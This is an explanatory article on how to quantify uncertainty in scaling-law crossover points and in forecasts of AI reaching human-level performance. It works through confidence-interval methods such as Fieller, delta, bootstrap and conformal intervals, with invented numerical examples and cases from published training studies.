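# Reporting uncertainty in scaling crossover points and claims that AI matches human performance

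## What crossover points and human-level claims are

A crossover point is the scale, budget or date at which two performance curves meet and the better option changes. AI developers look for these points because the method that does best in small, cheap experiments can be the wrong choice for a large training run. Many claims comparing AI with people take the same form. A claim of human parity means that a system performs as well as a stated human group on a stated task, so a point on the machine's performance curve is at or above the human score. A forecast that AI will match people by some year is an estimate of when the curve will reach that score.

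Published crossover points and human-level claims usually give a single number, such as 10^22 operations, four hours, or the year 2030. That number normally comes from a curve drawn through a limited set of measurements and often extended well past them.

### Computation, loss and benchmarks

A language model contains millions or billions of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to improve the model's predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Researchers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common estimate, which Zhao and Ren (2026) also use in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, is six operations per parameter per token. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. At the upper end, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* compares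 10^27 FLOP to running a standard laptop for 30 million years.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. It is the average, over all tokens in the text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, and one that always gave it a probability of one half would score 0.69. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports losses on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, while a model with a loss of about 0.76 produced groundbreaking mathematics.

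Most claims about ability are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, because loss does not correspond to any task that people care about. The human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same benchmark.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted curve relating a model's error to its size, training data or training computation. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, describe the practical use: developers train a family of small models, fit the curve, and choose designs and datasets for a large model without training every candidate at full size. For computation, the usual formula is

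L(C) = E + aC^(-b)

L is the loss and C is the training computation. E is the irreducible loss, which under the law would remain however far the model is scaled. The term aC^(-b) is the part of the loss that more computation can remove, where a sets its size at the starting scale and b sets how fast it shrinks.

The values below are invented. C is in units of 10^20 FLOP, and both methods have an irreducible loss of 1.700. Method A has a = 1.00 and b = 0.155; method B has a = 1.10 and b = 0.175.

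| Training computation (FLOP) | Removable loss, A | Total loss, A | Total loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.000 | 2.700 | 2.800 |
| 10^21 | 0.700 | 2.400 | 2.435 |
| 10^22 | 0.490 | 2.190 | 2.191 |
| 10^23 | 0.343 | 2.043 | 2.028 |
| 10^24 | 0.240 | 1.940 | 1.919 |

Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the removable part by 10^(-b), which is 0.70 for A. The first tenfold increase lowers A's loss by 0.30 and the fourth by 0.10. Halving the removable part takes 2^(1/b) times the computation, about 88 times for A. Method B starts worse but improves faster, and it overtakes A at about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, the same size as the training run worked out above.

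Jared Kaplan and colleagues left the irreducible loss, E, out of the curves in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and noticed a contradiction. Several orders of magnitude beyond their experiments, their computation curve dropped below the lowest loss that their data curve allowed, so the laws had to break down at or before the point where the two met. Leaving E out also distorts the slope, b, and can easily make it less than half its proper value, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). But nobody can look up the value of E, and OpenAI acknowledges that it does not know how much of its test data is unpredictable in principle.

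The word "law" therefore overstates how general the formula is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, calls it a local empirical model because the slope can differ between experimental ranges. Using the curve outside the range researchers measured is extrapolation, and estimating almost any interesting crossover point requires some.

### Log scales

Computation in the table runs from 10^20 to 10^24, and no ordinary axis can show that range: the first four rows would sit in the leftmost tenth of the chart. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiplications. Each step from 10^20 to 10^21 to 10^22 takes up the same width, and each is one decade, a tenfold change. If both axes are logarithmic and one first subtracts E from the loss, a scaling law becomes a straight line with slope -b:

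log(L - E) = log a - b log C

When only the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis shows dates, a straight line means exponential growth.

Errors in these quantities are usually multiplicative too. If an estimate of 4 hours could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the range is 2 to 8 hours. That range extends 2 hours below the estimate and 4 hours above it, but on a log scale the two distances are equal, each 0.30 of a decade. Writing "4 hours, plus or minus 3" would give a range of 1 to 7 hours, which is wrong at both ends. Errors in an exponent can also look smaller than they are. An estimate of 10^24 FLOP, "give or take half a decade", runs from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenfold spread in the size of the training run.

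Some intervals are lopsided even on a log scale. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate is 2.4 times the lower end, while the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so the test could do little to limit the estimate from above.

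### One structure behind several headline figures

Each of these figures gives the value of x at which a curve reaches another curve or a fixed line, and only the meaning of x differs between them.

In comparisons of training methods, x is scale. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) introduced the name "scaling-law crossover" for cases where one technique is better below a critical scale and another is better above it. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) gives a recent example, in which a more compute-intensive training schedule performs worse than an ordinary Transformer, the standard language-model design, below a certain budget and better above it. Under the paper's fitted law, the two curves can meet only once.

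A time horizon is the task length, measured by how long humans take, at which a model is predicted to succeed with a given probability. The research group METR fits a falling curve of success against task length and finds where it crosses the horizontal line at 50%.

In a forecast, x is the date. If skilled people average 80% on a test, and the best model scores 50% and gains ten points a year, a straight line puts the crossing three years away. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports this kind of extrapolation, with its long-run trend reaching tasks of one month of human work, or 167 working hours, in 2030.

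The variable x can also be money. In July, METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and AI agents make equal progress on the same problem. Agents make more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The trial problem was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. METR put the cost of human progress at very roughly $2,500 per 1% improvement, and estimated that the agents' expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,000.

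A crossover point need not exist. METR's exists only if the returns to spending on agents fall off faster than the returns to spending on people. A crossover found in one setting also need not appear in another. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each up to 128 attempts at every competition problem. In two pairs of 1.5-billion-parameter models, one model led with few attempts and the other with many, but the same protocol found no statistical support for a crossover in two pairs of 7-billion-parameter models.

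### Four sources of error

*Sampling error* arises because a study covers only some of the cases it could have covered. Two sets of fifty tasks drawn from the same pool of thousands will give slightly different scores. Training runs vary in the same way, since each starts from random parameter values. Choshen and colleagues estimate that this changes the loss by up to 4%, and every gap between methods A and B in the invented table is smaller than that. With a single run per method at each scale, either method could come out ahead in any row by chance.

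*Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) gives a real example from insurance pricing. A model called TabM took the lead at about 2 million records, but the gaps there were no larger than the variation between random starts. Its lead was clear at 3 to 4 million records. The data therefore support TabM's advantage on large datasets much more firmly than they support a crossover point of 2 million.

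*Measurement error* is inaccuracy in individual readings. For example, a tester who is new to a piece of software may take six hours over a task that most experts finish in two, and the six hours go into the records. In a March analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Where nobody had completed a task under timed conditions, researchers had guessed its length, and 80% of those guesses fell within a factor of four. Adding tasks averages out errors that go both ways, but it doesn't reduce a consistent bias toward over- or underestimating.

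*Functional-form uncertainty* is doubt about which type of curve is right. Suppose a model family scores 40, 50 and 60 on a test in three successive years, and people score 90. A straight line through the model scores reaches 90 three years after the last score. An S-shaped curve that levels off at 85 never reaches 90, yet it also passes within half a point of all three scores.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, ran into this when comparing whether to put a network's normalization layers, which keep its internal values in a stable range, before or after each processing step. Putting them before gave better results across the sizes tested. When the researchers let each design have its own irreducible loss, the fitted curves crossed beyond the tested range, with the "after" design ahead from then on. With one irreducible loss for both designs, the "before" design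 stayed ahead. The crossover between the invented methods A and B is just as fragile. If B's irreducible loss were 1.725 instead of 1.700, a 1.5% increase, B would not overtake A at any scale.

Data can reduce this doubt. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas to training runs that used little computation, then used them to predict 112 runs that used much more. One new formula had an average error of 0.60%, and the standard law's error was 3.9 times as large. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise compares trend curves by how well each predicts data left out of the fit. Such a check supports a curve only over the range that the held-out data cover. Even if the formula is right, its parameter values still have to be estimated. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) kept the standard formula and looked for other parameter values that matched four published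 sets of training runs at least as well as the usual fit. Depending on which of these values were used, estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

*Doubt about what the test represents* remains even if every number is exact. A programming benchmark may count a change to a program as correct if it passes automatic checks, but the claim based on it is that AI can do a programmer's work. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, the maintainers of the software would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the checks of one widely used benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. One general reason for such gaps, according to Lee, is that benchmark tasks tend to be self-contained and easy to verify, while much paid work is neither.

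### What a confidence interval covers

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose ranges would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies, if the method's assumptions hold. Few laboratories can repeat a study many times, so analysts often imitate repetition with the bootstrap. They draw tasks at random from those in the study, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original. They refit the curve to the new set, record the answer, and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the answers is the interval. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a bootstrap interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

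Every round of that procedure draws on the same records, so if the recorded human times for long tasks are too high, they are too high in every round. Random timing noise widens the interval somewhat, but any bias it causes stays in the answer. The analyst also fits the same formula each time, to tasks from the same collection. The interval therefore describes sampling error and mostly leaves out the other three. The same is true of the error bands that researchers draw around an extrapolated scaling law. Zhao and Ren show one that widens with distance from the data, and they note that it is conditional on the assumed irreducible loss and the power-law formula.

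How much this matters varies. In METR's March analysis, the choice of tasks alone often moved a result by a factor of two in either direction. Replacing the success curve with reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 35%, which generally left them inside the published sampling intervals, even though those intervals weren't designed to cover uncertainty about the curve. But when METR applied its method to visual computer use, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. For a model with a four-hour horizon on software, that would mean roughly two to six minutes, far below the lower end of the intervals METR calculates from software tasks.

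## How fitting errors grow when a crossing point is calculated

### The crossing formula

If two methods follow power laws without irreducible loss, a few lines of algebra give their crossing point. Write the loss of method A as a_A × C^(-b_A) and the loss of method B as a_B × C^(-b_B). Taking logarithms turns both curves into straight lines:

log L_A = log a_A - b_A log C

log L_B = log a_B - b_B log C

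At the crossing, C*, the two losses are equal. Setting the right-hand sides equal and collecting the terms in log C gives

log C* = (log a_B - log a_A) / (b_B - b_A)

The numerator is the difference between the log intercepts (the heights of the lines where log C is zero), and the denominator is the difference between the slopes. The formula also works for two methods with the same irreducible loss, because that loss cancels. For the invented methods in the earlier table, log 1.10 divided by 0.020 is 2.07, so they cross 2.07 decades above 10^20 FLOP.

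In practice it helps to move the zero point. If C is in FLOP, log C = 0 means a training run of one operation, and an error in the slope tilts the line and throws off its height at that remote point. Let x instead be the number of decades from the centre of the data, meaning the average log computation of the runs. The crossing is then

x* = (A's lead at the centre) / (B's gain per decade)

with both quantities in log10 loss. If both methods have runs at the same scales, the sampling errors in the top and bottom of this fraction are independent.

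This example uses a new pair of methods, A and B, with no irreducible loss. At the centre of the data, A leads by 0.010 in log10 loss, so B's loss is 2.3% higher. B gains 0.005 on A, or about 1.2%, with each tenfold increase in computation, so they cross at x = 2, or 100 times the central computation. In the table, A's lead stays at 0.010 and only B's gain changes.

| B's gain per decade (log10 loss) | Crossing, in decades from the centre | Multiple of the central computation |
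|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 1.7 | 46 |
| 0.005 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 0.004 | 2.5 | 320 |
| 0.003 | 3.3 | 2,200 |
| 0.002 | 5.0 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 10^10 |
| 0 | none | none |

Each step down the table lowers the gain by 0.001, a change of less than a quarter of one percent in loss per decade. The first step moves the crossing by a third of a decade, but the step from 0.002 to 0.001 moves it by five decades. A small error in the gain shifts the crossing by an amount proportional to 1 divided by the gain squared, so halving the gain quadruples the shift.

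Competing methods often have similar slopes because many are variations on one design. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, tested a modified language model that trained up to 40% faster than a standard one, and found that its loss improved with computation in the same way as the standard model's. A crossing calculated from two such curves would depend almost entirely on noise. Fitting errors affect the saving in computation much less, because the saving equals the lead divided by the slope itself. With a shared slope of 0.05, a lead of 0.010 corresponds to 0.2 of a decade, so the worse method needs about 1.6 times the computation, and an error of 0.001 in the slope hardly changes that.

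The time until a trend line reaches a fixed human score is also a ratio, the remaining distance divided by the trend's slope. When the trend is steep and well measured, that slope has a much smaller relative error than the difference between two similar slopes.

### Fieller's method

Suppose A's lead and B's gain each have a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.001. The lead is then ten times its standard error and the gain is five times its own, so both are well measured by ordinary standards.

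Fieller's method, which dates from the 1940s, turns them into an interval by testing every possible crossing in turn. If the methods really cross at x, then the lead minus x times the gain should be zero apart from sampling error. The standard error of that difference is the square root of (lead error)² + x² × (gain error)². The 95% interval consists of every x for which the difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. In thousandths of log10 loss, the condition is

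(10 - 5x)² ≤ 1.96² × (1 + x²)

The solutions run from x = 1.34 to x = 3.38, or from about 22 to 2,400 times the central computation. These are the scales at which the fitted lines are too close for the data to show which method is ahead. The interval extends 0.66 decades below the estimate and 1.38 decades above it, so it is lopsided even on a log scale.

If the standard error of B's gain rises to 0.003 and everything else stays the same, the lower limit falls to about 8 times the central computation and there is no longer an upper limit. Beyond the estimated crossing, B's lead grows by 0.005 per decade, but the margin of error grows by nearly 0.006 per decade (1.96 × 0.003), so the lead never exceeds the margin of error, however far one extrapolates.

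The algebra also allows crossings below 10^-11 times the central computation. These occur when the gain is slightly below zero, so the lines cross at a tiny scale and move apart as the scale increases. In practice, B either overtakes A somewhere above 8 times the central computation or never does.

*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) proves geometrically that the method is exact if the estimates are normally distributed. The method gives an ordinary interval when the denominator is significantly different from zero and an open-ended range otherwise, as in the second version of the example. If the lead at the centre is also too uncertain, the method may exclude no values, because the data are compatible with zero divided by zero.

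Von Luxburg and Franz cite a result showing that any method that can't produce unbounded limits for a ratio can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. Methods that always give two finite limits are therefore not a general solution, although many researchers prefer them and distrust a confidence interval without an upper end.

### The delta method and the bootstrap

The delta method replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation near the estimate. For independent errors it gives

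SE(x*) = x* × √[(lead error / lead)² + (gain error / gain)²]

In the first version of the example, the standard error of the crossing is 2 × √(0.01 + 0.04), or 0.45 of a decade, so the 95% limits are 0.88 of a decade (1.96 standard errors) on either side of x = 2. The bootstrap here redraws training runs instead of tasks and recalculates the crossing for each redrawn dataset. The last row below gives the range of the middle 95% of these crossings, assuming that the redrawn leads and gains are normally distributed with the stated standard errors.

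| Method | Gain error 0.001 | Gain error 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| Fieller | 22 to 2,400 times | above 8 times, or no crossing ahead |
| Delta | 13 to 750 times | 0.4 to 24,000 times |
| Bootstrap, middle 95% | 22 to 2,400 times | about 10^-10 to 10^16 times |

The delta interval in the last column is wrong at both ends. It includes a crossing at the centre of the data, where A's measured lead is ten standard errors from zero, and it excludes the real possibility that B never catches up.

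The bootstrap works well in the first version. In the second, about one redrawn dataset in twenty has a negative gain, which moves the calculated crossing from far above the data to far below it. The middle 95% of the calculated crossings then covers everything in between, including the scales where A is clearly ahead. Discarding those datasets because they contain no future crossing would remove the evidence that there may not be one.

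Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, compared the methods in simulations and concluded that the delta method and the standard bootstrap give acceptable 95% limits if the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of its value. Here, B's gain must be more than three times its standard error. In a real example from the paper, the denominator was only just significantly different from zero. Fieller's upper limit for the ratio was 498, while every alternative Franz could apply gave an upper limit below 10.

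Delta limits can differ greatly from Fieller's even in a case that passes the test. In the first version of the example, the gain is five times its error, yet the delta method's upper limit is less than a third of Fieller's. The delta method puts a symmetric interval around an estimate whose uncertainty is asymmetric, so the true value lies beyond one end more often than the other. A genetics paper, *A statistical measure for the skewness of X chromosome inactivation*, found this imbalance for a different ratio, using 10,000 simulated datasets per setting. Fieller's intervals covered the true value about 95% of the time, while the delta method's coverage was too high or too low in most settings.

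The delta method is better suited to predicting a point on a single curve than to calculating a crossing point, because the prediction doesn't require dividing by an uncertain number. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) used it that way in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, which compares two methods of training models on images and captions. For one model, they predicted 79.6% accuracy on a standard image-classification test, with an interval from 78.8% to 80.4%. Earlier researchers had measured 79.2%. For the amount of computation at which one training method overtakes the other, they gave a range spanning a factor of ten.

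A weakness of Fieller's method is that it assumes normal errors. For skewed data, Franz recommends a modified bootstrap. It resamples the data to estimate how far the test quantity (the lead minus x times the gain, divided by its standard error) strays from zero, and takes its cut-offs from that spread instead of using 1.96. It can therefore return an open-ended range when the data do not bound the crossing point. With fewer than about 15 observations, though, the intervals from all the bootstrap methods in his simulations contained the true value slightly too rarely, and many scaling studies have no more runs than that for each method.

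Selective reporting can make any of these methods unreliable. For example, researchers might publish a crossover only when its interval has two ends. Fieller's method reaches 95% coverage partly because open-ended intervals count as successes, and Franz points out that the coverage of the remaining intervals can be arbitrarily low.

### What determines the slope error

For a straight line fitted by least squares to n runs, the standard error of the slope is

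SE = σ / (√n × spread of log computation)

Here σ is the typical scatter of a run around the line, in log10 loss, and the spread is the standard deviation of the runs' log10 computation. When runs are evenly spaced, the spread is a little under a third of the range they cover. The line's fitted height at the centre has a standard error of σ/√n. For the gap between two methods with equal numbers of runs at the same scales, both errors are √2 times as large.

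Both versions of the example could come from experiments with eight runs per method and a scatter of 0.002 (roughly half a percent of the loss). If the runs are evenly spaced over about three decades, the lead and the gain each have an error of 0.001. Squeezing them into a single decade leaves the error of the lead unchanged but triples the error of the gain to 0.003. The crossing therefore has an upper limit with three decades but not with one, even though the number of runs and the noise are the same.

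Half a percent is small compared with the scatter of up to 4% that Choshen and colleagues report for random starts. If each run scattered by 1% instead, the three-decade design would give an interval from about 7 to more than 10^13 times the central computation.

The factor of 1.96 is also slightly too small, because it is correct only when the scatter is known. If researchers estimate the scatter from the same 16 runs they used to fit two heights and two slopes, the factor should be 2.18, and the original interval of 22 to 2,400 becomes 19 to 4,500.

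The slope error is inversely proportional to the spread of the runs but only to the square root of their number, so doubling the range reduces it as much as quadrupling the runs. In the first version of the example, stretching the eight runs over six decades narrows the interval to between 32 and 450 times the central computation. Using 32 runs per method over the original three decades narrows it to between 42 and 340 times. The second interval is slightly narrower because extra runs also improve the estimate of A's lead at the centre, which extra range doesn't.

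Extending the range upward takes far more compute than extending it downward. Adding a decade and a half at the top multiplies the compute for the largest run by about 30, whereas small runs need very little by comparison. Lourie and colleagues calculate that if data grow in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. They also note that errors at the ends of the range harm an extrapolation more than errors near the middle do. Their proposed designs therefore use many runs at the smallest scale to find good settings there.

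All of this assumes that one straight line on the log scale fits the whole range. That assumption failed in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), where the losses fell steeply at first and more gradually later, and a single power law was too low at small scales and too high at large ones. Adding smaller runs to such data would shrink the formula's standard error but pull the fitted slope further from the one that applies to large models.

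### What an unknown irreducible loss adds

When the loss includes an irreducible term, E, log(L - E) follows the straight line, so the analyst has to know or estimate E before comparing slopes. The slope depends heavily on the value of E. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, the fitted exponent was about 0.048 when the researchers restricted E to small values and about 0.074 when they let it grow large. B's entire advantage in slope in the example above was 0.005, about a fifth of that difference.

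Some of this error cancels if both methods have the same irreducible loss, since a wrong value distorts both slopes in the same direction. To see how much, suppose researchers have measured the first pair of invented methods, A and B, only at 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, without noise. The true irreducible loss is 1.70 for both. The researchers assume values for the irreducible losses and fit the other two parameters of each curve so that it passes exactly through the measured points.

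| Assumed E for A | Assumed E for B | Calculated crossing (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.7 × 10^21 |
| 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| 1.90 | 1.90 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| 1.70 | 1.65 | 7.6 × 10^21 |
| 1.70 | 1.75 | 5.3 × 10^22, then back at 7.5 × 10^23 |
| 1.70 | 1.80 | none |

If A and B are assumed to have the same irreducible loss, varying it across the wide range from 0 to 1.90 moves the crossing by a factor of five. The crossing is much more sensitive to errors that make the two values differ. If B's irreducible loss is set 0.05 (3%) too high, B overtakes A later, leads by only about 0.001 units of loss, and then falls behind again. If it is set 0.10 too high, B never overtakes A. All these curves fit the four measurements perfectly.

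A third scale would help to distinguish the fits, but real runs are noisy and the differences are small. At 10^22 FLOP, the fit with 1.80 predicts a loss for B only 0.6% above the true one. Lourie and colleagues drew repeated samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes between 4 million and 34 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each sample. The laws agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. The researchers argue that extrapolating far enough amounts to comparing two irreducible losses, which can't be determined from small models until their curves begin to flatten.

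Errors in E also don't simply add to the errors already counted, because they are coupled to errors in the curve's slope and starting height, as Zhao and Ren note. A higher E leaves less removable loss at every scale, and a steeper slope can then make the curve fit the same measurements. Mlodozeniec and Frei mapped the parameter values that fit one invented dataset well and found a long, curved region rather than a small cluster around the best fit. Fieller's formula, which uses two standard errors, doesn't apply to such a region. An analyst can still calculate the gap between the two curves at each scale for every acceptable fit and see where its sign is uncertain.

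More careful fitting solves only part of this problem. The usual software starts from a grid of guesses and keeps the best result. On four published sets of runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei showed that its fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest attainable. They wrote a search that divides the possible parameter values into boxes and discards every box that provably can't contain a good enough fit. Yet even among fits within 1% of the optimum on another invented dataset, two curves extrapolated to 300 times the largest run differed 75-fold in the computation needed to reach the same loss. An ordinary bootstrap can miss such alternatives because it keeps only one best fit per redrawn dataset. Their 1% band isn't a confidence interval, because a 1% worse fit doesn't correspond to a particular probability, but it does show that very different curves can fit the data almost equally well.

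### Conformal intervals for scaling laws

The intervals so far describe uncertainty about fitted curves, but a laboratory planning a large run also wants to predict that run's loss. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, explain why bootstrapping the fitted curve gives too narrow an interval for this prediction. The bootstrap interval shrinks as runs accumulate, but a new run still has its own random variation, and the formula's predictions may be consistently too high or too low.

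Conformal prediction measures past forecasting errors. The analyst fits a law to some of the runs, predicts others that the fit didn't use, and records how far off the predictions were. If 90% of the predictions were within 2% of the measured loss, the 90% interval for a new run is roughly the forecast plus or minus 2%. The method works with any fitted formula and doesn't require normally distributed errors.

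*Conformalized Scaling Laws*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, compared conformal intervals with ordinary least-squares intervals in a 2026 simulation based on the Pythia family of language models. At held-out scales above the fitted range, the 95% least-squares intervals had only 61% coverage. The conformal intervals were wider and reached 89.7% coverage, with a target of 90%.

The study reports the 61% figure as joint coverage, which usually means that all the held-out results in a simulation have to fall inside their intervals. Even if each interval had exactly 95% coverage, five independent results would all fall inside their intervals only 77% of the time. The shortfall for a single forecast may therefore be smaller than the gap between 95% and 61% suggests. The conformal intervals still did better on the same measure, despite having a lower target.

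The coverage guarantee for conformal intervals requires exchangeability, which means that any ordering of the new run and the calibration runs would have been equally probable. A run ten times larger than all the others doesn't meet this condition. Even when the condition holds, the guaranteed coverage is an average over many datasets and many new cases. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) states that the guarantee doesn't apply to one particular input and doesn't control errors outside the range of the calibration data. Good coverage in a simulation shows that the method can work when the simulated law continues past the fitted range, but it doesn't establish that a real law will continue.

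Bryant and Liu calibrate in the direction of the extrapolation, by predicting larger runs from smaller ones. They sort the runs by computation, fit the law to the smallest 40% and predict all the larger ones. They then repeat this with the smallest 45%, 50% and so on up to 85%, collecting the errors at every step. This method assumes that the next extrapolation will go about as well as the earlier ones did, which is a weaker assumption than that runs are alike. With runs spread evenly over four decades of computation, the first fit predicts up to 2.4 decades ahead, but the last predicts only up to 0.6. The pooled errors therefore mix short forecasts with long ones and may be too small for a run two decades beyond all the data.

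Conformal intervals don't avoid the division by a small slope difference either. Suppose calibration gives each method a 1% margin in loss and, optimistically, that this margin holds at every scale. In the example where A leads by 0.010 and B gains 0.005 per decade, the two prediction intervals overlap from about 2 to 5,000 times the central computation.

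## Training experiments that predicted or measured a crossover

Training runs bracket a crossover if one method is ahead in the smaller runs and the other is ahead in the larger runs. The crossover then lies between two measured scales, at least for the models and data tested. If the same method is ahead in every run and only the fitted curves cross, the crossover is extrapolated, and it exists only if the fitted formula continues to hold beyond the largest run.

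Bracketing a crossover requires a clear winner at both ends. In the earlier example, method B gains 0.005 in log10 loss per decade, with a scatter of 0.002 per run. The gap between two single runs has a standard error of 0.0028, so it must reach about 0.0055 to be significant at the 95% level. The true gap reaches that size 1.1 decades from the crossing, so with one run per method on each side, the bracket is about 2.2 decades wide. Four runs per method at each scale would halve it.

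### Kaplan's two laws

The contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues noticed between their computation law and their data law arises because, in their fits, the most efficient way to use extra computation was to enlarge the model quickly and the dataset slowly. Data grew as C^0.26, where C is computation, so ten times the computation called for only 1.8 times the data. Under the data law, loss could fall no faster than D^(-0.095), where D is the number of training tokens. Combining these two relations gives a lower limit on loss that falls as C^(-0.025), but the computation law predicted that loss would fall faster, as C^(-0.050).

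Kaplan and colleagues put the crossover at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day. The model at that point would have roughly 10^12 parameters and a loss of about 1.7 per token. They warned that these values could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction, depending on the exact exponents.

The warning follows from the crossing formula. The exponent of 0.025 was rounded to 0.03, which shrinks the difference between the slopes from 0.025 to 0.020. If the crossing is four decades from the centre of the data, that rounding alone moves it by a decade.

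They still found the crossing informative because it put an upper limit on the scale at which the laws could hold, without requiring any runs at that scale. They also conjectured that it marked the point where Transformers would have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make the loss there, 1.7, a rough estimate of the irreducible loss. To support this, they argued that adding random tokens to the data would raise every loss by the same amount but leave the crossing at the same compute.

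*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reported the same inconsistency for models of small images but did not resolve it. It suggested, as one possibility, that the computation curve would bend near the crossing and then follow the data curve.

The conjecture about maximal performance has not held up. Developers have trained models with far more than 10^24 FLOP, and the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code was still falling in 2026. Kaplan's calculation also assumed that data would grow slowly with compute, but under the later Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, data grow as C^0.5. If the rest of the calculation is unchanged, the data limit on loss falls as C^(-0.048), almost parallel to the compute law, and the crossing moves beyond any practical amount of compute.

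### The mixture-of-experts cutoff

A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with several versions of each, called experts, and a router sends each token to one or a few of them. The total number of parameters can then grow with little extra computation per token.

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models, including dense ones for comparison. They used three routing methods, six base sizes and between 2 and 512 experts. The base size, N, counts only the parameters that one token uses. Leaving out a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, their law is

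log L = a log N + b log X + c log N log X + d

where X is the number of experts. For a given base size, the slope of log L against log X is b + c log N. A negative slope means that more experts reduce the loss. For the best routing method, b was -0.108 and c was 0.009, so the benefit shrank as models grew and vanished at log N = 0.108/0.009 = 12, or a trillion parameters. With unrounded coefficients, Clark and colleagues calculated 937 billion. The other two methods gave 85 and 83 billion.

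These cutoffs are far outside the range of the data. Clark and colleagues recommended routing for base sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters, and the cutoffs are 64 to 720 times larger. The cutoffs are also sensitive to c. If the benefit at 370 million parameters, one of the sizes in the study, stays as fitted, changing c to 0.010 lowers the best method's cutoff to about 450 billion parameters, and changing it to 0.008 raises it to 2.7 trillion.

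Every model in the study trained on 130 billion tokens. A base model with 937 billion parameters needs about 19 trillion tokens under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, or 144 times as many. Clark and colleagues gave each cutoff as a single figure, but warned that the values depended heavily on the number of training tokens and would probably rise with longer training.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, tested that dependence. They varied the training length from 16 to 130 billion tokens and the total model size from 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters across more than 100 runs. They also varied the size of the experts, splitting each standard expert into as many as 16 smaller ones and sending each token to proportionally more of them. When they chose model size, training length and expert size to suit each computing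 budget, their scaling law predicted that mixture-of-experts models would outperform dense models at every budget, and by more at larger budgets. A dense model would need 20 times the computation to match them at 10^20 FLOP, and more than 40 times above 10^25 FLOP.

They attributed the earlier cutoff to the fixed training length. As models grow and the data stay the same, every model becomes undertrained, and they argued that dense models then do better. Their fitted coefficients do not show this advantage for dense models. At 130 billion tokens, the part of the loss due to limited data is about 0.72 for mixture-of-experts models and 1.04 for dense ones. At equal computation per token, any advantage dense models have in the part due to limited model size is below about 0.05. The fitted law therefore still predicts a lower loss for mixture-of-experts models at 130 billion tokens, however large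 the model.

Another possible cause is that Clark's formula has no term for irreducible loss. Suppose the irreducible loss is 1.7 and experts always remove 10% of the rest. They then lower the total loss by 3.7% when the removable loss is 1.0, but by only 2.3% when it is 0.5. A straight line through these shrinking percentages eventually reaches zero, even though the experts still remove 10% of the removable loss.

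Later researchers have sided with Krajewski and colleagues in accounting for the amount of training data. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier laws, and only Clark's leaves it out. Developers' wide adoption of mixture-of-experts models doesn't test the cutoff, because the cutoff counts only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them per token, which is below the lowest of the three cutoffs.

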